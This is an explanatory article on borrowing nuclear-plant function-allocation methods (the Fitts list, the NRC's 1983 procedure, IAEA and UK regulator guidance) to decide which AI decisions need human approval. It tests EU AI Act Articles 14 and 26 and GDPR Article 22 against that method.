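# Using Nuclear Function Allocation to Decide Which AI Decisions Need Human Approval

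## Function allocation and human-in-the-loop requirements in outline

Function allocation is the part of system design in which engineers decide and record which functions go to people, which go to machines and which the two share. Nuclear engineers have had a step-by-step procedure for it since 1983, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, published one. People who write rules for artificial intelligence now face a similar choice. The European Union's AI Act and US policy on autonomous weapons both call for human involvement in what certain AI systems do. One possible way to choose which AI decisions must involve a human, and what the human must do, is to borrow the nuclear procedure.

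### Terms

A function is something the system must achieve, stated without saying who or what does it. In a company that uses an AI system to pay its suppliers, "pay genuine invoices on time" is a function, but "the clerk pays the invoices" is not, because it says who does the work. Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983) set out the nuclear procedure in *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions*. They define a function by its product, which may be material ("produce steam") or informational ("keep the grid dispatcher informed"). They doubt that designers can define a function without any solution in mind, since people imagine future machines by way of the ones they know. They therefore ask only that the solution stay general at first. Large functions also break down into smaller ones. For example, paying an invoice means checking that it is genuine, working out the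 amount and releasing the money, and these tasks can go to different people or systems.

Suppose an AI can only propose payments. It reads an invoice and drafts a payment, but a clerk must press a button to send the money. This arrangement has a human in the loop, meaning that the machine cannot complete the action until a person acts or approves it. Pressing the button is also prior approval, which is a person's consent to one specific action before it takes effect. The two terms are not equivalent. If the clerk had to type in the account number and the AI did the rest, the clerk would be in the loop without approving anything in the ordinary sense. A standing instruction to pay everything under $500 is not prior approval of any particular payment.

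A human is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. For example, the AI could send payments itself while a clerk watches a list of them and can cancel any payment within an hour. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (2025), a literature review from the NRC, calls this management by exception. It calls the in-the-loop arrangement, in which a person approves each action first, management by consent. The review also uses "in the loop" more loosely, for a person who keeps a working grasp of what the automation is doing. A clerk who approves two hundred payments in a morning without understanding any of them is in the loop in the approval sense but not in the looser one.

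An AI agent pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools, rather than only giving answers. An agent told to keep suppliers paid might search a mailbox for invoices, query the accounts database, write to a supplier about a wrong total and then log in to the bank to make the payment. It is harder to identify which of an agent's decisions needs human approval, because the payment follows many smaller choices, any of which may have been wrong.

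The last term, safety case, comes from safety engineering and means a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the company argues that its AI may safely pay invoices up to $10,000 because the clerk will spot the forged ones, it needs evidence that the clerk does spot them in time to stop the payment.

### The Fitts list

Researchers usually trace function allocation to a report on air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). The US Air Navigation Development Board had paid Fitts, Henneman and eight other psychologists to plan a research programme. They wanted a general way to divide work between controllers, pilots and equipment, so they compared what people and the machines of the day did well.

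| People did better at | Machines did better at |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and exactly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and changing procedure | Holding information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
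| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

The list was later nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) traces the nickname to 1970. More recent writers replace "men" with "humans" and call it HABA-MABA. Taken literally, the list means automating whatever the machine does better and leaving the rest to people. The AI would then match invoices to orders and add up the totals, and the clerk would deal with a letter from a known supplier giving a new bank account.

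Fitts and colleagues compared people only with the machines of their day, and wrote that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. They also admitted that the support for their list was uneven. Some of it came from measurement. In one set of flights, experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots, who then took 1.55 seconds on average to begin levelling the aircraft once they could see their instruments. Other parts were, by the report's own account, little better than informed opinion. Critics have since attacked the list on many grounds, but most discussions of function allocation still begin with it.

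Another passage in the same chapter bears more directly on human oversight. It sets out four possible roles for people in a future control system: none, monitoring an automatic system, performing only the critical functions, and doing most of the work with good equipment. Fitts and colleagues had serious doubts about monitoring. People with little to do become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep, and a person who must take over in an emergency needs to understand the situation as it stood just before. They therefore proposed that machines should monitor people, for instance by making it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. In the payments office, this would be software that prevents a clerk from paying the same invoice twice. A clerk who watches the list of outgoing payments, by contrast, has the job that Fitts and colleagues trusted people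 least to do. Their view was contested even in 1951. The chairman of the committee that issued the report warned in the foreword that some readers would disagree, and Fitts and colleagues listed the point as a hypothesis for research.

### Three Mile Island and the nuclear procedure

A list of the relative strengths of people and machines gives a designer little help when both would do a job well, when both would do it badly, or when the law already determines which must do it. Simple technologies can be developed without such help. Pulliam and colleagues give the example of the car, whose controls took some thirty years to reach a satisfactory form, over thousands of models from several hundred makers, designed by people who drove. Nuclear plants cannot be developed this way because each one takes years to build and is partly unique, several contractors share the design, the designers do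 not operate the plant, and it has thousands of instruments and thousands of controls.

Control room work is also mostly mental. Operators watch, compare and predict, then briefly touch a control, and an observer can learn very little from that touch about how they reached the decision. Likewise, the clerk's button registers the same click whether or not anybody has read the invoice.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, made this urgent. *The Human Factor in Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (Hanauer, 1982) describes how reactors of the time divided the work between machines and people. Automatic devices took the immediate steps of stopping the chain reaction, cooling the core and closing the barriers against a release, and people controlled the later removal of heat. At Three Mile Island, people made repeated errors. Somebody had left two valves closed before the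 accident, which blocked the backup water supply to the steam generators, and the operators took eight minutes to find out. They took more than two hours to recognise that a relief valve had stuck open. In the meantime, they misread the state of the reactor and so throttled back the emergency cooling that the core needed.

The investigators mostly did not blame the operators' errors on incompetence. A human factors study for the NRC's Special Inquiry Group examined how far control room design, training and emergency procedures had shaped the operators' performance. Hanauer reports that the group attributed the errors to important factors outside the operators' control, including misleading instruments. The President's Commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that more than 100 alarms had gone off in the early stages. The firm that designed the plant had never systematically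 checked how well the control room would work in a serious accident. The commission also found that, thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the reactor system's supplier had warned that operators in a similar event had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. The engineer had urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it sent none.

Function allocation was part of the response. Hanauer observes that equipment designers had divided safety actions between people and machines, and considers it an open question whether they had done it well. For plants already running, NRC guidance recommended establishing what the allocation actually was, which implies that nobody could look it up. For plants still in design, it called for an analysis that included the allocation of safety functions.

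In 1980 the NRC began to sponsor research on function allocation at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with a contractor called Biotechnology, Inc. The contractor had just reviewed recent US defence projects and found no case in which anyone had allocated functions in an orderly way across a whole system, even though defence regulations required it. Pulliam and colleagues argue that without an accepted method, the decision gets made by default, with designers automating whatever is easy or affordable and leaving people the rest, including chores that suit them badly. An AI developer who automates everything a model can do and then adds a confirmation box at the end has allocated functions in much the same way.

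The 1983 procedure replaces the default with a proposed allocation, a set of tests and a written record of the reasons. It offers only an orderly and rational way to consider a problem it calls intractable. Even so, *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation of Existing Nuclear Power Plants* (Kovesdi, 2022) describes it as the foundation for later standards and guidelines. The NRC, in its current guide for reviewing the human side of plant designs, expects applicants to allocate functions by a structured method and to give their reasons. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, has also issued guidance on assigning functions to people and machines and documenting the choices.

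### Performing, stopping and answering

A requirement for human involvement can concern who performs a function, who may stop it, or who answers for the result. These roles can go to different parties. For example, an AI may send a payment, a clerk may have an hour to cancel it, and the company may owe the supplier the money regardless of what the AI or the clerk did. The everyday term "human control" does not distinguish between these roles, and neither does a rule that requires only that a person approve, so the clerk who gives the approval seems to hold all three.

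Nuclear practice separates the three more clearly. Either people or machines may perform most control tasks, depending on how well each would do them, but Pulliam and colleagues hold that people should keep the power to set objectives, start and stop the process, and override the automatic controls when necessary. They allow an exception for some safety features that run automatically and that operators in the control room cannot fully control. They say these features are still allocated to people, namely those who designed them or set the policy behind them. Somebody did choose the automation, but by the same reasoning any payment system is under human control because a human built it. It is better to say that in these cases nobody in the control room can fully stop the function, and that others answer for it.

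The accident at Three Mile Island illustrates why this exception exists. Operators had the power to cut back the emergency cooling, and they used it wrongly. Interrupting a function can itself go wrong, so anyone allowed to do it needs enough information and time to do it well. For example, someone who can cancel payments may save money by stopping a forged one, but could cause serious harm by cancelling a genuine payment to a hospital's oxygen supplier.

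The President's Commission recommended, in Hanauer's summary, that responsibility and accountability for safe operation rest with the licensee, the company that holds the plant's licence. The operator on shift performs functions and can stop many of them, but the commission did not make the operator accountable for the plant. Requiring human approval for an AI decision does not settle whether the approver or the organisation is accountable, so a rule that names a human approver still needs to specify which.

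### Carrying the procedure over to AI

Using the nuclear procedure to decide which AI decisions need human approval is a proposal based on nuclear practice, law and human factors research (the study of how people work with equipment). The idea of applying the procedure outside nuclear power is old. Pulliam and colleagues expected it to work in other process industries without significant change, and in traffic routing, intelligence analysis and vehicle control with minor additions, but they offered no trial in any of those fields.

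NRC staff have come closer to applying function allocation to AI. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About Advanced Forms*, a set of slides on the 2025 review, Dickerson applies the "old method" to programming with an AI assistant. The AI writes and improves the code, searches for possible approaches and spots syntax errors; the person sets the analytical strategy, evaluates the code and its outputs, and understands what the results mean. This is a Fitts list for one job. It includes no tests of whether the person can evaluate the code, and it does not specify who may halt the work or who is accountable for it. None of the works named so far takes a general-purpose AI system through the full procedure. The 1983 method is respected, but Kovesdi finds notably few publicly available examples of its real use, even for reactors.

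The evidence on the proposal is therefore of several kinds. Legal and policy texts set out what people must do, but not whether they can do it. Theoretical arguments and literature reviews can expose a bad assumption but cannot measure how much harm it does. Controlled experiments measure how often people catch a machine's errors, under conditions simpler than real work. Timing data show whether a person could have acted soon enough. Records of AI agents in use show what users approve and interrupt, but usually not what would have happened otherwise.

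## How the nuclear method assigns a function to people or machines

The 1983 procedure is part of a 25-step design process that Pulliam and colleagues set out. For each function, the designers first choose a tentative engineering solution, such as a kind of pump or fan, and list what a person or machine will have to control in it. At step 11 they propose an allocation. They then sketch the crew, training and procedures it would need, and test it at step 19. A function that fails goes back to an earlier step, and the cycle repeats until every function passes.

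One example is the ventilation system of a reactor's auxiliary building, which houses supporting equipment. The system has to keep the building fit for people, cool the equipment and limit any leak of radiation, both in normal running and during a fire, a radiation leak or a failure of one of its own parts. Pulliam and colleagues publish a record of what the machines and the operators each do in this system, but they do not give the reasoning behind it, so any account of how a panel would reach that result is a reconstruction.

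A small panel makes the decisions. Its chair is normally a senior "allocator", an engineering psychologist or similar who belongs to neither the engineering team nor the human factors team. Members of both teams sit on the panel and try to reach a consensus, but the chair decides, even against the majority, and records the reasons and any important dissent. On early passes the panel should spend only a few minutes on each function, because each cycle involves several hundred decisions. At step 11 it therefore accepts its best first judgment, but at step 19 it rejects any allocation it is not reasonably certain about.

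The whole method relies on expert judgment rather than a fixed formula because designers cannot identify every variable that matters, and cannot practically measure many of those they do identify. Most of the decisions also involve value judgments, such as how much money a given gain in safety is worth. Engineers can calculate some of what a pump will do, but few reliable equations predict what a person will do, and there were almost no figures for mental work. Earlier methods failed partly because they relied on large tables of human performance data that did not exist. The procedure makes a panel's reasons visible, but it does not guarantee that two competent panels would agree.

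### The decision matrix

Pulliam and colleagues rate human and machine performance separately, because a function that people perform badly does not necessarily suit a machine. For example, people and machines are both poor at weighing many competing values against one another, and both are good at sorting objects by size at low speed. The decision matrix plots expected human performance from left to right and expected machine performance from bottom to top, each from unsatisfactory to excellent. Every function is a point on this chart, and the region it falls in suggests what to do with it.

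| Expected performance | What the panel does |
| --- | --- |
| People unacceptable, machine acceptable | Gives the function to the machine |
| Machine unacceptable, people acceptable | Gives it to people |
| Both unacceptable | Redesigns the function, or includes it only as a last resort |
| Both acceptable, people clearly better | Gives it to people unless something else overrides this |
| Both acceptable, machine clearly better | Ordinarily gives it to the machine |
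| Both acceptable, little difference | Decides on other grounds, such as cost, workers' preferences or experience with a proven design |

The nuclear method's example of a function that neither people nor machines could perform well is piloting an aircraft in the early days of flying. A matrix with one axis would have no place for this function, because it would force a choice between people and machines when both were bad options.

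The axes have no numbers because performance on a single function can include speed, accuracy, attention over a long shift and much else, and these have no common unit. This is true for both the human and the machine, which at this stage exists only as a concept. According to the paper, there is therefore no reasonable way to put values on the boundaries between the regions. This is candid, but it leaves the hardest part to the panel. If a payments clerk catches nine forged invoices in ten, the matrix can't be used to decide whether that is acceptable, so somebody has to decide how many forgeries the company can tolerate.

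The matrix also compares people and machines only as components of a control system. Law, cost, workers' preferences or a lack of suitable technology can override its result. For example, a function may fall well inside the machine's region and still go to a person because a statute requires it.

### The order of the questions

Step 11 starts with the cases in which the panel has no choice. These are mandatory allocations, which law, policy, safety or physical limits force on the designers whichever party would perform better. The panel asks whether automation is mandatory, and the answer is yes on any of four grounds:

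- the working conditions would harm people, for instance through heat or radiation
- the function needs speed, analysis or some other performance beyond human ability
- law or regulation demands automation
- safety policy or analysis calls for an action to start without the operators.

If automation is mandatory, the panel asks whether it is feasible. It is not feasible if engineers do not know how to do it, or if it would cost too much, arrive too late, or be too unreliable.

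The panel then asks whether a person must perform the function. Law or a labour agreement may require it. People may also need to perform the function to keep control of basic policy, such as whether the plant runs at all. Pulliam and colleagues also treat human performance as mandatory when no machine can do the job. As before, the panel then checks whether a person could actually perform the function. If only part of a function must go to a person or a machine, the panel splits the function and starts again with each part.

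If these questions don't settle who should perform a function, the panel breaks the work down into sensing, monitoring, processing information, interpreting it, deciding, storing and retrieving information, responding, and controlling. For each critical part, it describes in words how well people and machines would do. If the function is too large, or contains parts that need different treatment, the panel splits it. Otherwise it asks whether automation is clearly preferable, and then whether human performance is. If neither is, the panel can divide the work within the function. For example, a machine might collect and display readings while a person interprets them and decides. The authors expect a large proportion of functions to be shared like this. The panel allocates any remaining functions based on cost, consistency with earlier decisions or simple preference.

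After assigning a function to people or machines, the panel must also decide what the other will do. For each function given to people, it specifies the automatic support they will have and asks whether the plant could stay stable if the operator did nothing. For each function given to a machine, it specifies the role left to people, such as taking over in an emergency.

In the ventilation record, machines and people share the work. Thermostats run the fans, refrigeration and heating coils, and operators have the settings changed with the seasons. In normal running, a program positions the dampers, the movable plates that direct air through the ducts. In a fire or a radiation leak, the operators decide how to reposition the dampers, and motors move them so that the operators do not need to enter the building. A panel could have reached this result by splitting the function. Automation is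 preferable for holding a steady temperature, because this is routine work that a thermostat does more consistently than a person. Rerouting air during a leak depends on where the leak is and who is in the building, and in 1983 a panel might well have judged people better at combining that information.

### When the rules require a person who cannot do the job

The questions at steps 11.3 and 11.4 are the most useful part of the sequence for anyone writing approval rules. If human performance is mandatory but no person can perform the function adequately, Pulliam and colleagues hold that the panel cannot allocate the function to either a person or a machine. The panel must split the function, redefine it or find another engineering solution.

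A rule might require an operator to authorise any closing of the dampers, because closing them could cut off fresh air to people inside. If one kind of leak needed the dampers closed within ten seconds, no operator could read the alarm, find out who was in the building and make a sensible decision in time. The designers could split the function, so that a machine closes the dampers at once and a person decides when to reopen them. They could redefine it, so that people decide in advance which readings will trigger a closure. Or they could re-engineer the building, for example with ducts that hold back contaminated air for several minutes, to give the operator time to think.

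Each of these options has a drawback. If the function is split, nobody approves the closure itself. Deciding in advance amounts to a standing instruction, which might not count as authorisation under the rule. Longer ducts cost money. If the rule allowed none of these changes, the function would remain unallocated and the design unfinished. Giving the operator an "authorise" button and ten seconds to press it would not solve the problem. A law that requires a person to approve an AI's decision can create the same situation if the person lacks the time or the information to judge it.

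### What automation leaves to people

The 1983 method has six working rules for the human role. Under two of them, people keep the power to direct, stop and override the process. People should also know what the automation is doing and for what purpose. The control logic should receive information about people's actions so that it can take them into account. The displays should suit the way people perceive and act. Operators should also have enough "cognitive support" to take control if they have to.

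Pulliam and colleagues use an example to show why information has to flow both ways. An automatic device keeps the coolant in a vessel at a steady level. When a small leak starts, the device works as designed and replaces the lost coolant from the reserves, which hides the leak. The operator may notice nothing until an alarm sounds, and may then order more coolant from the reserves, which are already empty.

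Cognitive support means work and information that keep an operator's mental model of the plant up to date. Operators use this model to read instruments, predict what will happen next and diagnose faults. Controlling a process by hand makes them keep revising it. When a machine takes over, the operator becomes a monitor, learns more slowly, pays less attention and copes less well in an emergency. Better displays alone do not solve this, so under the nuclear method the system should both supply the right data and make the operator use them.

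The procedure therefore includes two steps that a comparison of abilities alone would not produce. At step 11.11, the panel gives people some tasks that a machine could do equally well, because the crew is already present and paid. These tasks must not be trivial or demeaning. At step 11.12, the panel can take a task back from automation if the operators would otherwise lose touch with the plant. The log entries that operators make in the ventilation example may serve this purpose, since a recorder could store the same figures without anyone looking at them. A payments office could apply the idea by having the clerk work out some payments without the AI. The method comes with no measurements of how well such tasks keep people alert, so this part of it is a reasonable hypothesis.

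Operators can override the controls, except for some automatic safety features. Pulliam and colleagues attribute control of these features to their designers. The IAEA's *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992) similarly argues that designers exercise authority through automation and that the machine has no authority of its own. The designers' control is limited because they exercise it years earlier, for conditions they foresaw at the time. The IAEA warns that automated systems may not respond predictably outside those conditions.

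Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) puts the exception into practice through the principle set out in its *Early initiation of safety systems*. Operators should be able to start a safety system but not negate its correct actions. Starting a safety system needlessly usually does less harm than stopping one that the plant needs, as happened at Three Mile Island when operators cut back the emergency cooling.

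### Testing the proposed allocation

At step 19 the panel puts each proposed allocation through six tests:

1. Can the operators meet the mental and physical demands of the control tasks?
2. Can they do so as whole human beings, given the length of shifts, heat, stress and the way the organisation treats them?
3. Does the design strike an acceptable balance between spending on equipment and spending on people?
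4. Will the planned crew, training, supervision and procedures be adequate?
5. Will the operators have enough cognitive support?
6. Will they find the job satisfying?

The panel generally considers each function alone and then all the functions the crew would have to perform at the same time, because a person may be able to do each task but not all of them at once. For example, an operator may manage the dampers well in a fire or in a radiation leak, yet fail when both happen together and other alarms are sounding. Pulliam and colleagues expected a review of existing plants to find few obviously dangerous allocations. They thought most safety problems would come from the combined effect of many poor allocations, which overload the crew or leave it with too little information.

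The test of cost includes a warning that when a project runs short of money, managers look first to cut items such as training and simulators. The allocation then depends on skills that nobody has taught. Similarly, a company could justify an AI system because experts will review its decisions, then later replace those experts with cheaper reviewers without reconsidering the allocation.

The panel does most of this testing by reasoning on paper, because the plant does not exist yet. It works from design documents and experience with similar plants, and can use results from a mock-up if there is one. A shortened version, with three of the six tests, was tried out on the ventilation system of Grand Tower No. 2, an invented plant assembled from parts of real American designs. The trial showed that a panel can carry out the tests, but not that plants designed this way have fewer accidents.

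### The IAEA's four classes

In 1992 the IAEA published a simpler scheme, prepared with the help of experts from eight countries. It sorts functions into those that only automation can properly perform, those that automation would perform better, those that should go to people, and those that people and machines should share. Only the first class is absolute, and the others depend on judgment. Cost, regulation, national policy and public attitudes may all affect the result. The IAEA aims for a satisfactory balance and does not expect a single correct one.

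The IAEA scheme has no class for functions that people must perform. It treats a legal requirement for human involvement as only one of the outside influences on the decision, although the IAEA recognises that designers can rarely change such a requirement. This makes the scheme less suitable for approval rules than the 1983 procedure, in which designers first determine whether a person must perform the function and then whether a person is able to.

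The IAEA also lists functions that should not go to people, including those that need great speed, accuracy or repeatability, and those in which an error would have severe consequences or would be hard to correct. Rules for AI, by contrast, often treat high stakes as a reason to involve a person. They differ largely because they make different assumptions about the machine. The IAEA describes automated systems as deterministic by design, and expects engineers to specify in detail what a system will do before they automate a function. A device that shuts down a reactor at a set pressure fits that description, but a language model that reads invoices does not, so severe consequences alone are not enough to determine which of the model's decisions should go to a person.

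The IAEA divides manual work into "hard manual", in which an operator follows a fixed procedure, and "soft manual", which covers planning, diagnosis and devising new strategies. It compares hard manual work to automation that uses a person as a component, even though the operator is usually said to have manual control. Designers should automate the most rigid procedures first. On this view, a clerk who approves every invoice that matches an order number adds little that a program could not. The clerk's judgment matters when the order number matches but something else looks wrong.

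The guidance also says that, if possible, a task should not return to people when the automation fails. Designers usually chose a machine because the task exceeded some human capacity, and people lose skills they don't use. Yet the IAEA accepts that people must handle extreme accidents, because nobody can specify in advance what a machine should do in them. These positions are hard to reconcile. The IAEA's partial answer is to design systems that fail gradually and are backed by other layers of protection, so that operators do not suddenly have to take over work they have hardly practised.

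### The UK regulator's demand for evidence

The current British guidance puts much more emphasis on proof. ONR's *Allocation of Function Between Human and Engineered Systems* (2023) advises the regulator's inspectors on how to judge an operating company's allocations. It recommends the IAEA's four classes as a helpful framework, but says that simple lists of what people and machines do best are unlikely to be good enough.

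The method starts from the principle that designers should minimise dependence on human action to keep a plant in a safe state or return it to one. Designers must also substantiate the allocation of safety actions by producing evidence that the assigned person or machine can perform the function under the expected conditions. The principle comes from ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), and the regulator has put a 2026 edition out for consultation. The 1983 procedure by Pulliam and colleagues also favours machines, giving them as much of the plant's mission as possible to unburden people. But it gives people the functions that they would clearly do better, and sometimes gives them work merely to keep them involved.

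ONR expects companies to set their criteria before they allocate any functions, so that nobody can choose criteria to fit a decision already made. The criteria should cover more than the relative abilities of people and machines. Automating a function creates new human work, such as maintenance and recovery from faults, which may be harder than the original task. Operators may also trust the machine too much, or keep using it despite evidence that its data are wrong. Functions can also conflict. For example, an automatic lock that protects a vital area from intruders may keep out an operator who has to get in quickly to deal with a fault.

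The guide offers a range of seven arrangements as an example of how finely a company might describe its choice.

| Arrangement | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Full local manual control | The operator works the equipment on the spot |
| Remote manual control | The operator works it from a distance |
| Remote manual control through technology | The machine modifies the operator's inputs, for instance by amplifying force or enforcing a limit |
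| Manually initiated sequence | The operator sees a need to act and starts an automatic sequence |
| Advisory sequence | The machine detects the need and advises the operator, who permits the action or carries it out |
| Transparent full automation | The machine acts, and informs the operator when it starts and when it succeeds |
| Opaque full automation | The machine acts without the operator's knowledge |

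Prior approval of an AI's proposal corresponds to the advisory sequence. The four arrangements above it also have a human in the loop, so a rule that requires only a human in the loop permits any of these five. Transparent full automation is closest to having a human on the loop, but as described it gives the operator only information. The design would have to provide separately a way to stop the action and enough time to use it.

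ONR also asks inspectors to look for biases in how a company allocated functions. A company may copy the convention in another hazardous industry, automate something because the technology exists or a commercial product includes it, or choose whatever costs least over the life of the plant. It may avoid software because a safety case for software is hard to write, or assume that an operator can perform a function because no machine can do so reliably. The IAEA had already warned against giving people a function simply because it was difficult to automate or because nobody had specified it precisely. The 1983 procedure can lead to the error of assuming an operator can do what a machine can't, because it treats the lack of a workable machine as a reason to require a person. It relies on its next question, whether a person can do the job, to catch that error.

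The strictest conditions apply to what safety engineers call credited human actions, which are those a safety case counts on. Under the principles that ONR reproduces, a company may count on an operator's action only if the operator has enough time to take it and adequate information to diagnose the fault. Existing plants must also have suitable written procedures, assurance that people follow them, and suitable training. By the same standard, a company that relies on a clerk to stop forged payments would have to show that the clerk has time to examine them, has the information to identify a forgery, has written instructions that people in the office follow, and has been trained to use them.

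Riskier or more complex allocations should be backed by more evidence. For a new reactor's control room, ONR expects trials of the complete system, including its people, technology, procedures and training. It also advises companies to monitor an allocation in use where appropriate, because trials are artificial and some problems appear only in real work. *Demonstration and Evaluation of the Human-Technology Integration Function Allocation Methodology* (Kovesdi, Hunton and colleagues, 2022) describes how to start gathering such evidence before a system is in service. For a first-of-a-kind digital upgrade of an American plant's control systems, the team held workshops built around operating scenarios. Their methods included expert observation and standard questionnaires about workload and situation awareness. This is better evidence than a panel's opinion, though questionnaires record how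 people felt about the work and can't show whether they would catch a rare fault.

Under the British principles, operators might no longer be responsible for closing the dampers in the auxiliary building. The company would have to compare how fast a leak could spread with how long an operator needs to notice the alarm, locate the leak and act. The displays would have to show where the leak was, and training would have to cover a simultaneous leak and fire. If closing the dampers counted as a safety system and the leak developed quickly, typically in under 30 minutes, the principles would call for the dampers to close automatically. Operators could still close them earlier if they saw a problem developing, and would manage the building afterwards.

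## The EU AI Act's human oversight rules tested against the method

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 covers how the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must build it so that people can oversee it. Article 26 covers whom the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign to oversee it. If a bank buys software to assess loan applications, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

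### Which systems count as high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can become high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU product laws and needs an assessment by an outside body. Or its intended purpose can appear in Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses. The Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as AI used in robot-assisted surgery and software that scores exams, sorts job applicants' CVs or rates people's credit. Annex III does not list paying a company's suppliers, so an AI sold only for paying invoices would normally fall outside Article 14.

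The Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, quotes the Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The law firm Arthur Cox explains that this is because a person's involvement cannot change the system's intended purpose. A bank therefore cannot avoid the rules by having an employee approve each of the AI's loan decisions. This agrees with the nuclear method, in which designers define a function before they consider who or what will perform it.

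The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, as credit scoring systems usually do.

AI agents are harder to classify because many of them have no single purpose. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as intended for those uses too. An agent sold for any kind of office work could therefore be high-risk even if most customers only use it to pay invoices. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a tool for sifting CVs can become responsible for the provider's duties. The guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

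### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, has five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The Article does not define "effectively", but the word matters because a stop button that nobody could press in time would hardly make oversight effective.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It covers risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The overseer is therefore a further barrier against risks that the rules on data, accuracy and testing have not removed. In a nuclear safety case, the overseer's task would be a credited human action.

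Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a provider of loan software might design it to withhold a rejection until a loan officer has opened the file, or might state in the instructions that officers should review a sample of rejections every week.

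Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

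The requirement about automation bias in paragraph 4 is weaker than it may look, because it does not require anyone to show that awareness of the bias changes what a person does. A loan officer who has attended a lecture on the bias may be aware of it and still accept every score.

The provider has to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". This qualification is sensible for safety equipment, because an unlimited power to override an AI that closes a gas valve would conflict with the British nuclear principle that operators should not negate a safety system's correct actions. The reference to a safe state matters because a surgical robot cannot safely stop at any moment, whereas stopping a loan system usually just leaves applicants waiting.

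The first four paragraphs require that people be able to oversee the system, but not that they approve each decision in advance. A person can reverse an output only after the system has produced it, and a stop button is most useful when the system is running by itself. Under these paragraphs alone, a bank could let its AI reject applicants immediately while an officer watched the results and corrected mistakes, which would put the officer on the loop.

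### The two-person check

Paragraph 5 applies to remote biometric identification, which is identifying people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

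This is close to prior approval, although the two people confirm a person's identity and do not necessarily approve what happens next. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, two people must confirm the match before staff turn the visitor away. Somebody else may decide whether doing so is justified.

The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the check is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A country can therefore use its own law to remove the second check from some of the most serious uses, where a wrong identification can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

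A second reviewer also adds less protection if both reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their errors are unrelated, both will confirm one false match in 25. But if the same blurred photograph or high match score misleads them both, the figure could stay near one in five. Paragraph 5 requires separate verification, which should help. However, Recital 73 allows one of the two to be the person operating the system, and says the check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay.

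### The deployer's duties

A provider cannot choose the bank's staff, so part of the responsibility passes to the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers can still decide how to organise their own staff and resources to carry out the measures the provider has specified.

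Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk as defined by the Act, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law.

These duties fall on organisations, and Article 26 does not make the individual loan officer answerable for the system. The President's Commission on Three Mile Island similarly placed responsibility on the plant's licensee rather than the operator on shift.

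Article 14's requirements on monitoring and interpretation cover the information an overseer needs. Neither Article mentions the overseer's time, unless "necessary support" includes it, although British nuclear guidance makes time a condition for any credited human action. Evidence is another weak point. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, organisations often point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough to document their oversight. A chart showing who has the job is not evidence that this person catches errors.

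### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

A bank that lets its AI reject applicants must also comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

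The GDPR therefore goes further than Article 14 of the AI Act for decisions about individuals, but it doesn't always require approval in advance. The bank can have a person make the decision or, if an exception applies, let the machine decide and have a person review the case afterwards if the applicant asks. European data protection authorities have advised that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

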